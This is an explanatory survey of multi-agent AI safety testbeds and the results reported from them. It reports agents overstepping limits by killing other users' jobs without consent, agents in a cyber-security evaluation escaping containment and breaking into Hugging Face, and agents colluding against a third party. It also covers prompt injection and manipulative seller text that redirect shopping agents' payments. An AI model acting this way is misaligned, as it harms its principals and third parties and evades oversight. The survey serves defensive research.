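# Multi-agent testbeds for AI safety: building simulated marketplaces and multi-organisation workflows

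## What a multi-agent testbed is and what it must do

A multi-agent testbed is a controlled environment in which researchers record how several AI agents trade, negotiate or work together. It is meant to show what goes wrong between agents before companies and individuals trust them with real money, goods and data.

In this field, an agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and sending messages, for example by searching listings, haggling with a seller and then paying. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Both terms follow the usage in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which concedes that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is blurry.

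Most groups of agents in use today have a single principal. A software company might split a job among ten coding agents, and if two of them make clashing edits, the company can overrule either one. In a multi-principal setting, the agents answer to different principals, whose interests may conflict. A buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, and usually nobody has the authority to instruct both of their agents. Having separate principals can cause problems even when their interests align. Two self-driving cars with different owners can collide if each wrongly predicts which way the other will swerve, even though both owners want to avoid a crash.

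### Why test agents together

Suppose a user asks an agent to sell one used phone. A buyer offers $200 and the agent accepts. In a separate conversation, another buyer offers $210 and the agent accepts that too. Each conversation looks like a polite negotiation with a fair price, so a reader would have to see both, and know there is only one phone, to notice that the agent has promised it twice. The example is modelled on a case in *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated second-hand marketplace where all five tested models tried to promise one item to several buyers.

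A tester who thought of this failure could catch it with one agent and two scripted buyers. Other failures are harder to reproduce that way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, distinguishes four cases: interaction may leave a failure unchanged, make it worse, be the only reason it occurs, or involve a security property that exists only among several principals. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives an example of interaction making a failure worse. An outsider planted a link to an editable "constitution" in one agent's memory, which is already a failure with one agent. That agent then sent the link, unprompted, to another agent, which gave the outsider a way to influence both.

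Researchers need a comparison to separate these cases. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent serving every user, called a coordinator, with a team that has one agent per user and receives the same requests. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each want a queue of computing jobs done overnight, but their shared budget of tokens (the units in which AI providers meter use) is too small for all the jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30%, and teams without messages achieved 7%. Each request was within the models' abilities, so the shortfall comes mostly from coordination.

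The disadvantage of having many agents can depend on their instructions. In another environment, a fully booked clinic, the same model's teams got the patient seen on time and rebooked the displaced patient in 70.5% of urgent cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Better instructions about when and how to book raised the teams' rate to 95.3%. A testbed is useful partly because it lets researchers change one thing, such as an instruction, and run the episode again.

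The general case for this kind of testing comes from Hammond and colleagues. Developers build and test AI systems in isolation, they argue, although the systems will soon meet one another. They sort the resulting failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents share a goal and still fail to reach it together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals end up with an outcome that some of them could have improved on at no cost to the rest.
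- Collusion: agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as when sellers keep prices high together.

They name seven conditions that make such failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new opportunities for attack.

Hammond and colleagues argue that multi-agent systems would still need testing if every agent faithfully served its principal, because faithful agents inherit their principals' disputes and even agents with very similar aims can produce disastrous results. Two experiments in their report give this some support. In the first, they trained one model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,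 compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The second, taken from earlier work, concerns misuse by a single person. Individual models produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time, while a capable, cautious model combined with a weaker, unrestricted one did so 43% of the time.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and the driving experiment was designed so that the agents' conventions would clash. They show that individually sound agents can form an unsound system, but not how often this happens among current agents doing ordinary work. Measuring that requires experiments under more natural conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents in the configuration planned for deployment and letting them interact over many rounds, because these failures take time to develop and a question-and-answer test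 will generally miss them.

### The parts of a testbed

Designs differ a great deal, but the same parts recur. The shared-budget experiment contains nearly all of them.

| Part | What it is | In the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The simulated world and its rules | Queues of jobs and a token budget smaller than the demand |
| Tools | The actions open to an agent | Commands to submit, resize, cancel or kill jobs |
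| Channels | The ways agents reach one another | Direct messages and a means of finding other agents |
| Tested agents | The agents whose behaviour researchers measure | One agent per user, all running the same model |
| Background agents | Other agents, held fixed so that different tested models meet the same company | None |
| Records | The log of what happened | Transcripts, actions and other data from each episode |
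| Scoring | The rules that turn records into results | Value of finished jobs as a share of the best possible plan |

Agents sometimes make false claims to one another, so researchers cannot tell from a transcript alone who owned what. They check what agents say against a ground-truth record, which is the environment's own record of facts such as ownership or permission. In the phone example, it is the inventory entry showing one phone. Many testbeds can also store a saved state, a copy of the whole testbed at one moment. Researchers start several runs from the same copy and change only the model or the instructions.

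Researchers can calculate some scores directly from a testbed's records. In a market, for instance, they can compute consumer welfare, which is the sum, over customers, of the value each received minus the price paid. For other questions, no database entry holds the answer. Paliskara and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that labels behaviour according to a written rubric, to check whether agents that shut down a colleague's job had first obtained agreement. These labels can be wrong, so a testbed that relies on an LLM judge has a second source of error besides the agents.

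A testbed is the whole experimental set-up: the environment, agents, tasks, records and scoring. A sandbox, a term people often use interchangeably with "testbed", is the isolation that stops the agents from affecting anything outside the set-up. A programmer who confines a coding agent to a sealed virtual machine has a sandbox but no testbed. An experiment in which agents trade people's real belongings is a testbed, even though it is designed to affect the outside world.

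A testbed's sandbox can also fail. According to Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation found a shared directory and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All the agents belonged to one company, so even a single-principal test can need strong containment.

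### The 2026 funding call and its five requirements

On 11 June 2026 several funders offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. They are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), lists "sandboxes and testbeds" first among four priority areas and gives virtual marketplaces, simulated ecosystems and multi-organisation workflows as examples. The other three are the science of agent networks, the infrastructure through which agents identify and trust one another, and methods of oversight.

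The four areas are in a deliberate order. The full text of Schmidt Sciences' call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes the lack of realistic, reproducible environments as the first major bottleneck, because without them researchers cannot easily compare results in the other three areas.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers one- to two-year grants in two tiers, one up to $300,000 and the other up to $1 million. If every grant were $1 million, the fund would pay for ten projects across all four areas. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce awards in autumn 2026. The foundation's list of blog posts, which runs to 9 September 2026, includes no such announcement.

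Schmidt Sciences says a testbed should be scalable, with a realistic number of agents and a suitable variety of tools and knowledge. It should also be high-fidelity, capturing how the most advanced agents behave instead of replacing them with crude abstractions. It should be safe and secure enough for researchers to study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it, and reproducible so that two teams can compare their methods.

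The remaining requirement is external validity, the degree to which a testbed's results hold in deployment. The call asks for a principled account of when people should and should not trust a conclusion drawn from simulation. A testbed could meet that standard even if its results were wrong for many real settings, provided its builders could identify those settings.

The requirements conflict, and the call itself mentions the tension between scale and fidelity. A market of 1,000 agents that each act 12 times a day for 30 simulated days needs 360,000 model calls per run, assuming one model call per action. Ten repetitions under each of three sets of instructions bring the total to 10.8 million. A research group that cannot afford this with the best models can reduce the cost by using cheaper models or fewer agents.

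The results from the shared-budget experiment suggest that saving resources by using a substitute model or fewer agents can change the findings. Opus 5 agents never killed or shrank another user's job without consent. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same company, did so 0.59 times per episode on average, and the GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times. A researcher who substituted one of these models for Opus 5 would have reported a kind of interference that Opus 5 did not show. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may account for part of the fall, but there would have been little sign of it in a study limited to four agents.

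Schmidt Sciences invites work on a compromise, which is to replace the most advanced models with small models trained to imitate them. The imitation is hard to check because a small model may behave like the large one when two agents interact but differently when many do. The direct way to find out is to run the full simulation with the large model at least once, which is expensive.

### Four approaches and what divides them

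Researchers have taken four main approaches to building testbeds. The first uses small games with a known best outcome, so researchers can easily measure exactly how far agents fall short of it. The second simulates a marketplace, in which agents search, bargain and pay under rules like those of real commerce. The third simulates organisations, and has agents from different companies or departments work on a task that spans them. The fourth runs trials with real people, goods or competitors. The Arena in ARIA's Scaling Trust programme belongs to this fourth group.

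The funders' call excludes "toy systems", including repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless applicants have a credible method for extending the results to agents with tools and lasting memory. This rule is reasonable for a fund meant to fill a gap in realistic testing, but it can make it hard to tell how badly the agents did, because in an open-ended market nobody may know what the best outcome was.

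Much of the remaining disagreement is over who should play the other agents. They can be fixed scripts, cheap models, advanced models or people, and each choice involves a trade-off between realism and scale or control. The choice also affects what it takes to repeat a result, since the same agents can behave differently each time and a company may withdraw the model an experiment used.

Behaviour in a simulation may not predict behaviour in deployment. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Builders can make the test harder to recognise by connecting it to real websites, accounts and counterparties, but each connection also gives the model a way to act outside the sandbox.

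## Small games with a known best outcome

In a small enough game, researchers can list every combination of choices open to the agents, score each one and find the best. This gives them an exact standard for judging the agents. Small games are also cheap to run. All the experiments in *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which covered 19 models, cost about $2,000. Because a small game has few features, a researcher can change one, such as a private message channel, and see what difference it makes.

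### Repeated games and haggling

The simplest of these games come from economics. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 two-player games against one another. Each game gave the players two options and lasted ten rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two players who cooperate score 8 points each per round, and two who defect score 5 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 10 and the cooperator scores 0.

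Akata and colleagues divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had played for its benefit. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 85% across all games and 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family, largely by refusing to cooperate. When a scripted partner defected once and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It earned 10 points a round and its partner earned none, although the pair could have earned 16 between them. GPT-4 therefore looks strong when measured on individual success but weak on joint success, so a testbed's builders have to decide whose best outcome to use as the standard.

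In another game, the players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a scripted partner that alternated, so the two matched only half the time. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round, so it could recognise the pattern but did not act on it. Asking the model to predict the partner's move before each choice improved its coordination. In a more complex environment, it would have been much harder to tell whether the model had missed the pattern or had recognised it and not acted on it.

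*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed between generations from the same company. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%, so one model's cooperation rate may be a poor predictor of its successor's. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

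In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to commerce, in which buyer and seller agents haggle over a real car, electronic device or property for up to 30 rounds. Both agents know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost and only the buyer knows its budget. One side's gain on the price is the other's loss, so no price is best for both. The price still has known limits, since the seller should not accept less than the cost and the buyer should not exceed its budget. In some runs the researchers set the budget 20% below the cost, so the only correct result was to walk away.

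All nine models sometimes exceeded their budget as buyers or sold below cost as sellers. The worst, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 3.0% and 0.3%. Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Other buyers kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had stated its final price.

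Zhu and colleagues also estimated that, compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, weaker buyer agents paid 1% to 2% more and weaker seller agents received 7% to 14% less. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs, which makes the results a poor forecast of real merchants' losses but does not affect tests of whether a seller respects the limit in its instructions.

### How Terrarium works

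Haggling sets two agents against each other. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Terrarium*, built a framework for studying larger groups that share a goal but not their information. Their meeting-scheduling environment shows how to build one:

1. **Write the joint goal as a scoring function.** Ten agents arrange 15 meetings, each in one of ten hourly slots. The group earns a point for every attendee who prefers the chosen slot. It earns more for attendees who can actually get there, given their other meetings and the travel time between buildings. This function is the ground-truth objective.
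2. **Give each agent private data.** An agent knows its own preferred slots and can schedule only the meetings it organises. To learn what suits the other attendees, it has to ask them.
3. **Set up the message boards.** The researchers draw a factor graph, a diagram that links each decision to the parts of the score it affects. The graph determines which agents belong to which board. Agents can read their boards and add messages but cannot delete any. Using several boards spares agents from reading conversations that do not concern them.
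4. **Let the agents plan and then act.** They post messages for a fixed number of rounds, after which each agent commits to its choices by calling a scheduling tool.
5. **Score the result.** A search finds the highest and lowest possible scores for that scenario, and the researchers place the agents' score on a scale between them.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 83 out of 100 at scheduling meetings. It scored 66 in an environment where eight homes time their appliances to draw less from the main grid, and 58 in one where six agents coordinate the colours of their outfits. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 73 on meetings, 77 on home energy and 58 on outfits. Its higher score on home energy may be misleading, because small models often left some decisions unmade and the researchers excluded those runs.

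The framework also lets researchers attack the group of agents and measure the effect. With GPT-4.1-mini scheduling meetings, the normal score was 81.8. One hostile agent reduced it to 81.7, and three rounds of planted false messages reduced it to 79.1. Each score had a margin of between 5 and 10 points, so both drops could be noise. Nakamura and colleagues write that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but in this test one agent lowered the score by only 0.1 points. Readers can check the claim against the score only because the environment has a ground-truth objective.

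Other attacks succeeded completely. An agent told to protect other agents' private information gave it to an attacker. In another attack, the attacker flooded an agent with so much text that the model returned an error in all 30 runs. A known best outcome covers only what the builders put into the scoring function. The meeting score does not include privacy, so the researchers used an LLM judge to check the leaked details.

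### Regret and coalitions

Terrarium's environments are versions of a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). A DCOP has a set of agents, a set of decisions, a finite list of options for each decision, and a rule assigning every decision to one agent. It also has a set of scoring functions, each of which depends on some of the decisions. The agents try to maximise the sum of these functions:

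$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k} f_k(\mathbf{x}_{S_k})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the complete set of choices, and $S_k$ is the group of decisions that affect scoring function $f_k$. If $\mathbf{x}^{*}$ is the best possible set of choices, the regret of any other set is the amount by which it falls short:

$$\text{regret} = F(\mathbf{x}^{*}) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ana, Ben and Cleo each have an agent, and each agent chooses either 9:00 or 14:00 for a meeting. There are eight combinations of choices, which produce four kinds of result:

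| Choices | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 14:00 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| All three at 9:00 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Ana and Ben together, Cleo at the other time | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Ana and Ben at different times | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best joint score is 10. But Ana and Ben would each gain a point by meeting without Cleo, so their agents form a coalition. They tell Cleo's agent that they have chosen 14:00, and then choose 9:00. The coalition's total rises from 4 to 6, Cleo's score falls from 6 to 1, and the joint score falls to 7. Regret is 10 − 7 = 3. The worst possible joint score is 2, so regret could have been as high as 8. A researcher comparing different games would divide by that maximum and report 3/8, or 0.375.

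Joint regret does not show who gained, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a regret for each agent in Colosseum. This is how much more the agent could have scored by changing only its own choice. Neither Ana's agent nor Ben's could have done better, so each has a regret of 0. Cleo's agent could have scored 5 by choosing 9:00, so its regret is 4. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it, which here is 4 − 0 = 4.

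This measure can miss harm. If Cleo had been unable to meet at 9:00, her agent would have had no better choice, so its regret would have been 0. The coalition advantage would have been 0, although Cleo would still have lost 5 points.

A regret score also can't show whether agents colluded, since the three agents could have reached the same 7 by mistake. Language models often fall short of the best outcome without colluding, as the teams in the shared-budget experiment did. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare a suspect group with the same group under normal conditions, and have an LLM judge rate its messages for collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual human did.

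### What Colosseum found

Colosseum runs on Terrarium and has three environments, in which agents schedule meetings, allocate software tasks, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. In the main experiment, the researchers opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They neither asked the agents to collude nor described the channel as special. Each of the 19 models played the same ten scenarios with and without the channel.

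The pair's coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The average change was +0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to +1.19, so the experiment did not detect a general gain. The judge's collusion score did rise reliably, by 0.51 points on average. Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper" because the agents' messages look more collusive, but their actions do not reliably benefit them.

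In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini and 50 scenarios, coalition advantage did rise, by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers had picked that model because it showed a large effect in the first experiment, and they treat the result as exploratory. The result is a reason to run the larger test on other models.

When the researchers told two agents to maximise their combined reward, coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point for the same number of models. Some coalitions still failed. In one such case, the researchers tested whether the order of play was to blame by letting the colluding agents, which ran Moonshot's Kimi K2, choose first. The agents still gained little, although better options were open to them. They had coordinated poorly, which the researchers could establish only because they could calculate what each agent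 might have chosen instead.

In the hospital environment, a coalition's success depended on whether it included the agent that controls the shared stock of supplies. Coalitions with this agent could usually gain an advantage while the hospitals' joint regret stayed at its normal level, between 0.04 and 0.09, so an overseer who watched only the joint score would have missed them. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful actions and did worse. When a coalition that included the supply agent set out to damage the group, accepting losses of its own, joint regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30.

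The meeting environment showed a similar gap between what agents believe and what they do. As more hostile agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week, more of the other agents believed it, but the joint score changed less than the beliefs did. A researcher who looked only at messages would probably have overestimated the damage.

### Partners the agents have not met

Most of Colosseum's experiments use the same model for every agent. Agents that deal only with copies of themselves may develop behaviour that fails with other agents. DeepMind's Melting Pot addressed this problem before language-model agents were common. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presented the first version, which had about 85 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error.

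*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) isolates agents' ability to deal with unfamiliar agents by testing them in an environment they already know. Developers train a group of agents in that environment. Testers then place some of them among background agents they have never met, and the score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. The builders trained the background agents by reinforcement learning too, so they didn't have to design every one by hand.

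Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) took the same approach with language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a simulator in which agents act by describing their actions in ordinary language. Contest entrants built agents that then met unfamiliar partners in situations where interests partly overlap and partly conflict, such as negotiations. The score reflects how well an agent finds and secures gains from cooperation across different partners and settings.

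Unfamiliar partners make a test more realistic, but they weaken the main advantage of a small game, which is that the best outcome is known. The best an agent can do depends on its partners, and the builders may not be able to calculate it. The scores are therefore better for ranking agents than for measuring how far each fell short of the best outcome.

### What small games leave out

Critics object that these games omit much of what makes real agents risky. A deployed agent may search through thousands of offers, use dozens of tools, remember past dealings and work for days. In a one-step game, an agent that cheats cannot lose future customers. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that Colosseum leaves out memory and delayed effects. They also acknowledge that its measures require researchers to know who is in the coalition, which an investigator in a real market would have to discover.

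Small games can show what can cause a failure, but not how often it will happen in deployment. Akata and colleagues, for example, showed without a realistic setting that a model could predict its partner's behaviour and still fail to adapt to it. Colosseum's results do not measure how often office agents will collude, and showing that any simulated behaviour carries over to real use requires separate evidence.

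Even in a small game, it can be hard to tell what caused a result. Colosseum's private channel let two agents communicate secretly, but it also gave them more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues could not fully separate the two effects. A control with an extra public channel would help.

The objective can also be wrong. Colosseum's hospital environment awards 15 points for each unit of supplies that one hospital sends to another. Under this formula, two hospitals could both earn points by swapping identical kits, without helping a patient. Agents that did this would have low regret, possibly lower than that of agents that focused on patients instead. Builders can look for such loopholes by reading the highest-scoring solutions before they test any agents.

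Some failures cannot occur in a small game. A buyer's agent with only one seller can give in too early on price, as some agents did when Zhu and colleagues gave them generous budgets, but it cannot make the mistake of ending its search before it reaches a better seller. To study that mistake, researchers need many sellers and a way to search among them, as in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that runs from search to payment.

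## A simulated marketplace from search to payment

Magentic Marketplace is an open-source simulation in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues built it at Microsoft, and their paper, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), describes its design and how that year's models behaved in it. In a typical run, a customer wants empanadas and free parking. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks some of them about their menus and parking, receives offers and pays for one.

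Most earlier experiments covered only one stage of a transaction, such as a negotiation between two agents. Bansal and colleagues simulate the whole transaction because parts that work well on their own can fail in combination. For example, a poorly worded search may return the wrong restaurants. The agent then writes to them and receives their offers before any good ones. An experiment that began with the negotiation would not show that the search caused the problem.

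The two sides also start with different information. A customer agent isn't told which restaurants have parking or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents aren't told the customer's budget. They can find out only by asking. A person would rarely phone thirty restaurants about parking, but an agent can easily message them all, which is the main reason to expect that agents on both sides could improve a market.

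### Three endpoints and five actions

The market runs on a central server that keeps the catalogue of businesses, passes on messages and handles simulated payments. Each agent is a separate program that sends requests to the server over the web, much as it would to a commercial shopping platform. The server accepts requests at three addresses, called endpoints:

- Register: an agent submits its name and a description of its services, and gets back a token that identifies it from then on.
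- Protocol: the server returns a list of the actions that agents can currently take and the format of each.
- Action: an agent submits its token and the action it wants to take, and the server carries it out.

Five actions go through the third endpoint.

| Action | What the agent sends | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A query and any constraints | Customer agents |
| Send a text message | A recipient and the text | Both |
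| Send an order proposal | A recipient, with items, quantities and prices | Business agents |
| Send a payment | The ID of the accepted proposal and a payment method | Customer agents |
| Receive | Only the request itself, which returns any waiting messages | Both |

Agents look up the available actions while the market is running, so researchers do not have to build a fixed list into each one. If researchers add refunds, for example, the new action appears in the protocol endpoint's list, and any agent that reads the list can start using it. Older agents' existing requests still work, so researchers can run old and new agents in one market, including simple scripted agents. The old agents may still get different results, because they are now competing with rivals that offer refunds.

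Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a rival environment in *Agentic Commerce World*. Comparing the two, they credit Magentic Marketplace with a two-sided market and private information for each side, but mark it as lacking authorisation checks and any means of reconstructing the market's state. In their own design, a platform checks each proposed action against the market's rules. Only approved actions take effect, and messages cannot change records. Replaying the approved actions in order from the same starting point reproduces the final state.

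Their results show why such a log is useful. In one set of tasks, 861 runs scored below full marks, and 99 of these ended in the same state as a fully correct run of that task. A researcher who checked only the final orders and payments would have missed the errors in those 99 runs.

### Generating customers and businesses

Bansal and colleagues use synthetic data for two kinds of market, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. They generate it in three stages:

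1. They create a universe of items, each with an average price and a standard deviation. Some are items that customers will want, and the rest are distractors that fill out the menus.
2. They create the customers. Each wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. No customer's order is contained in another's. A language model then writes the order up as an ordinary request.
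3. They create several businesses around each customer's order. Every one of these has the wanted items, some distractors and its own prices, but only some have all the amenities.

One sample customer, Alice Babel, asks for a crispy flautas plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her target price is $10.99.

The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. In both, three businesses are built around each customer's order, and only those three should sell everything in it. If an agent in the medium market sees 100 search results, at least 97 of them should be missing something its customer wants. In a real city, dozens of restaurants might be able to fill the same order.

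### Putting a value on a purchase

Each customer has a value for getting the whole order, and a purchase either satisfies the request completely or not at all. The customer's utility is

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is the value, $F$ is the fit and $P$ is the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the wanted items, so at an average price the customer's gain equals the business's revenue.

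If the wanted items cost $12 on average, their value is $24. Buying a match for $11 gives the customer $24 − $11 = $13. Buying a mismatch for $9 gives 0 − $9 = −$9, even if the only thing missing is live music. An agent that buys nothing scores 0, which is better than buying the wrong meal.

Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. It excludes the businesses' earnings, so if a customer pays $13 instead of $11 for the same meal, consumer welfare falls by $2 even though the business gains $2.

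To interpret the totals, the researchers compare the agents with four baselines that use no agents. Each baseline starts from the businesses that sell all the wanted items, but the baselines differ in which other factors they use. For example, suppose three such restaurants charge $11, $9 and $13. The first and third have every amenity, but the second has no live music. If the customer's value is $24, they would gain $13 at the first, lose $9 at the second and gain $11 at the third.

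| Baseline | How it chooses | Customer's average gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random, items only | At random among all three | $5 |
| Cheapest, items and prices | The lowest price, ignoring amenities | −$9 |
| Random, items and amenities | At random between the two suitable restaurants | $12 |
| Optimal | The cheapest suitable restaurant | $13 |

An agent that averages $12 has probably learned which restaurants are suitable but made little use of their prices. Most of the available welfare comes from finding any match, and choosing the cheapest one saves little.

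### Good search makes most of the difference

The researchers tested the agents with two kinds of search. In "perfect search", each customer agent receives the three best matches at the start. In "lexical search", the agent writes its own query, and the server returns pages of ten businesses based on their menu items. Comparing the two separates failures to find the right businesses from failures in dealing with them.

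With lexical search, the proprietary models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, achieved more welfare than the first two baselines. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. They also beat random choice among suitable businesses, so they must have used prices as well as amenities.

The smaller open models lost more when they had to search for themselves. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, still beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market with both kinds of search. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b did badly even with perfect search. The researchers read seven of its runs and found that it stopped before paying, confused its own role or bought from business after business. An experiment that ended with an agreed price would not have detected the missing payments.

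### More search results, less welfare

Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the medium restaurant market and found that longer lists reduced welfare, even though an agent can read a hundred listings more easily than a person can. Welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what that model could do.

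A blog post that accompanies the paper, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate totals, out of a possible 2,200 or so.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

The post's text gives GPT-5's final total as 1,400, but its chart description gives about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall in the paper. GPT-4o had the smallest percentage loss, but GPT-4.1 still did better with 100 results.

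Contacting more businesses didn't prevent the decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, and its welfare still fell. GPT-4.1 sent only about five to ten and did best, perhaps because it was better at picking which businesses to contact.

Microsoft calls this a "paradox of choice", after the idea that people choose worse when they have more options. But given how the researchers generated the businesses, almost all the extra options here should have been unsuitable, so the experiment shows that agents cope badly with irrelevant results. To find out whether they also cope badly with many good options, researchers would have to generate more matching businesses per customer and keep the list the same length.

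Bansal and colleagues suggest that the effect may come from their own design decisions combined with the agents' limitations, and may not be inherent to markets run by agents. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses has more text to keep track of. It is also more likely to receive a poor proposal early, and agents tend to accept early proposals.

The all-or-nothing scoring also affects the size of the losses. Suppose each of 100 customers would gain $13 from a match and lose $9 from a mismatch. Each wrong purchase then lowers welfare by $22, so about 39 wrong purchases are enough to reduce the total by 65%. If the agents that failed bought nothing instead, the same reduction would take 65 failures. Now suppose that a meal without live music is still worth $18 to the customer. Buying it for $9 would then gain the customer $9 instead of losing $9, and the same behaviour would look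 much less harmful. Reporting welfare together with the share of customers who got everything they asked for would make the percentages easier to interpret.

Newer models can search far larger catalogues when they have suitable tools. Fan and colleagues gave agents 60 tasks on a catalogue of 785,022 listings, with tools to filter, sort and page through them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.1% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 91.4%, although the lowest of the ten models scored 56.1%. These scores aren't comparable with the welfare totals, because they include partial credit and the agents faced counterparties that followed fixed rules. They still suggest that a large catalogue is manageable if the agent can narrow it down before contacting sellers.

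### Sellers that manipulate

In another experiment, one business tried to attract customer agents through the text of its own description. The researchers compared an honest description with five manipulative ones:

- fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- fabricated reviews and claims of popularity
- warnings about food poisoning at competitors
- a basic prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent
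- a stronger injection that announced an emergency and accused named rivals of crimes or contamination

They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the five manipulation tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the small Qwen3-4b to send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and popularity claims also won that business extra payments from the two open models.

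Low payments to a manipulator do not always mean that a model resists manipulation. Qwen3-14b paid the manipulative business very little, but it rarely managed to pay anyone, so researchers need to look at payments to the honest businesses too.

Once a manipulation wins every sale, counting payments also cannot show how much worse the manipulator's offer could become before agents refused it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) address this by showing a model two products that match on price, rating and specifications, with one promotional sentence added to one of them. They then raise that product's price in steps until the model chooses it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures the strength of the sentence. Six of their conditions each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases that measured their strength ranged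 from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Most of the models in that study are also old, and its reference model was GPT-4o, but the method would work well in Magentic Marketplace. Researchers could measure the effect of each attack in dollars by raising the manipulative restaurant's prices until customer agents chose another restaurant.

### The first proposal usually wins

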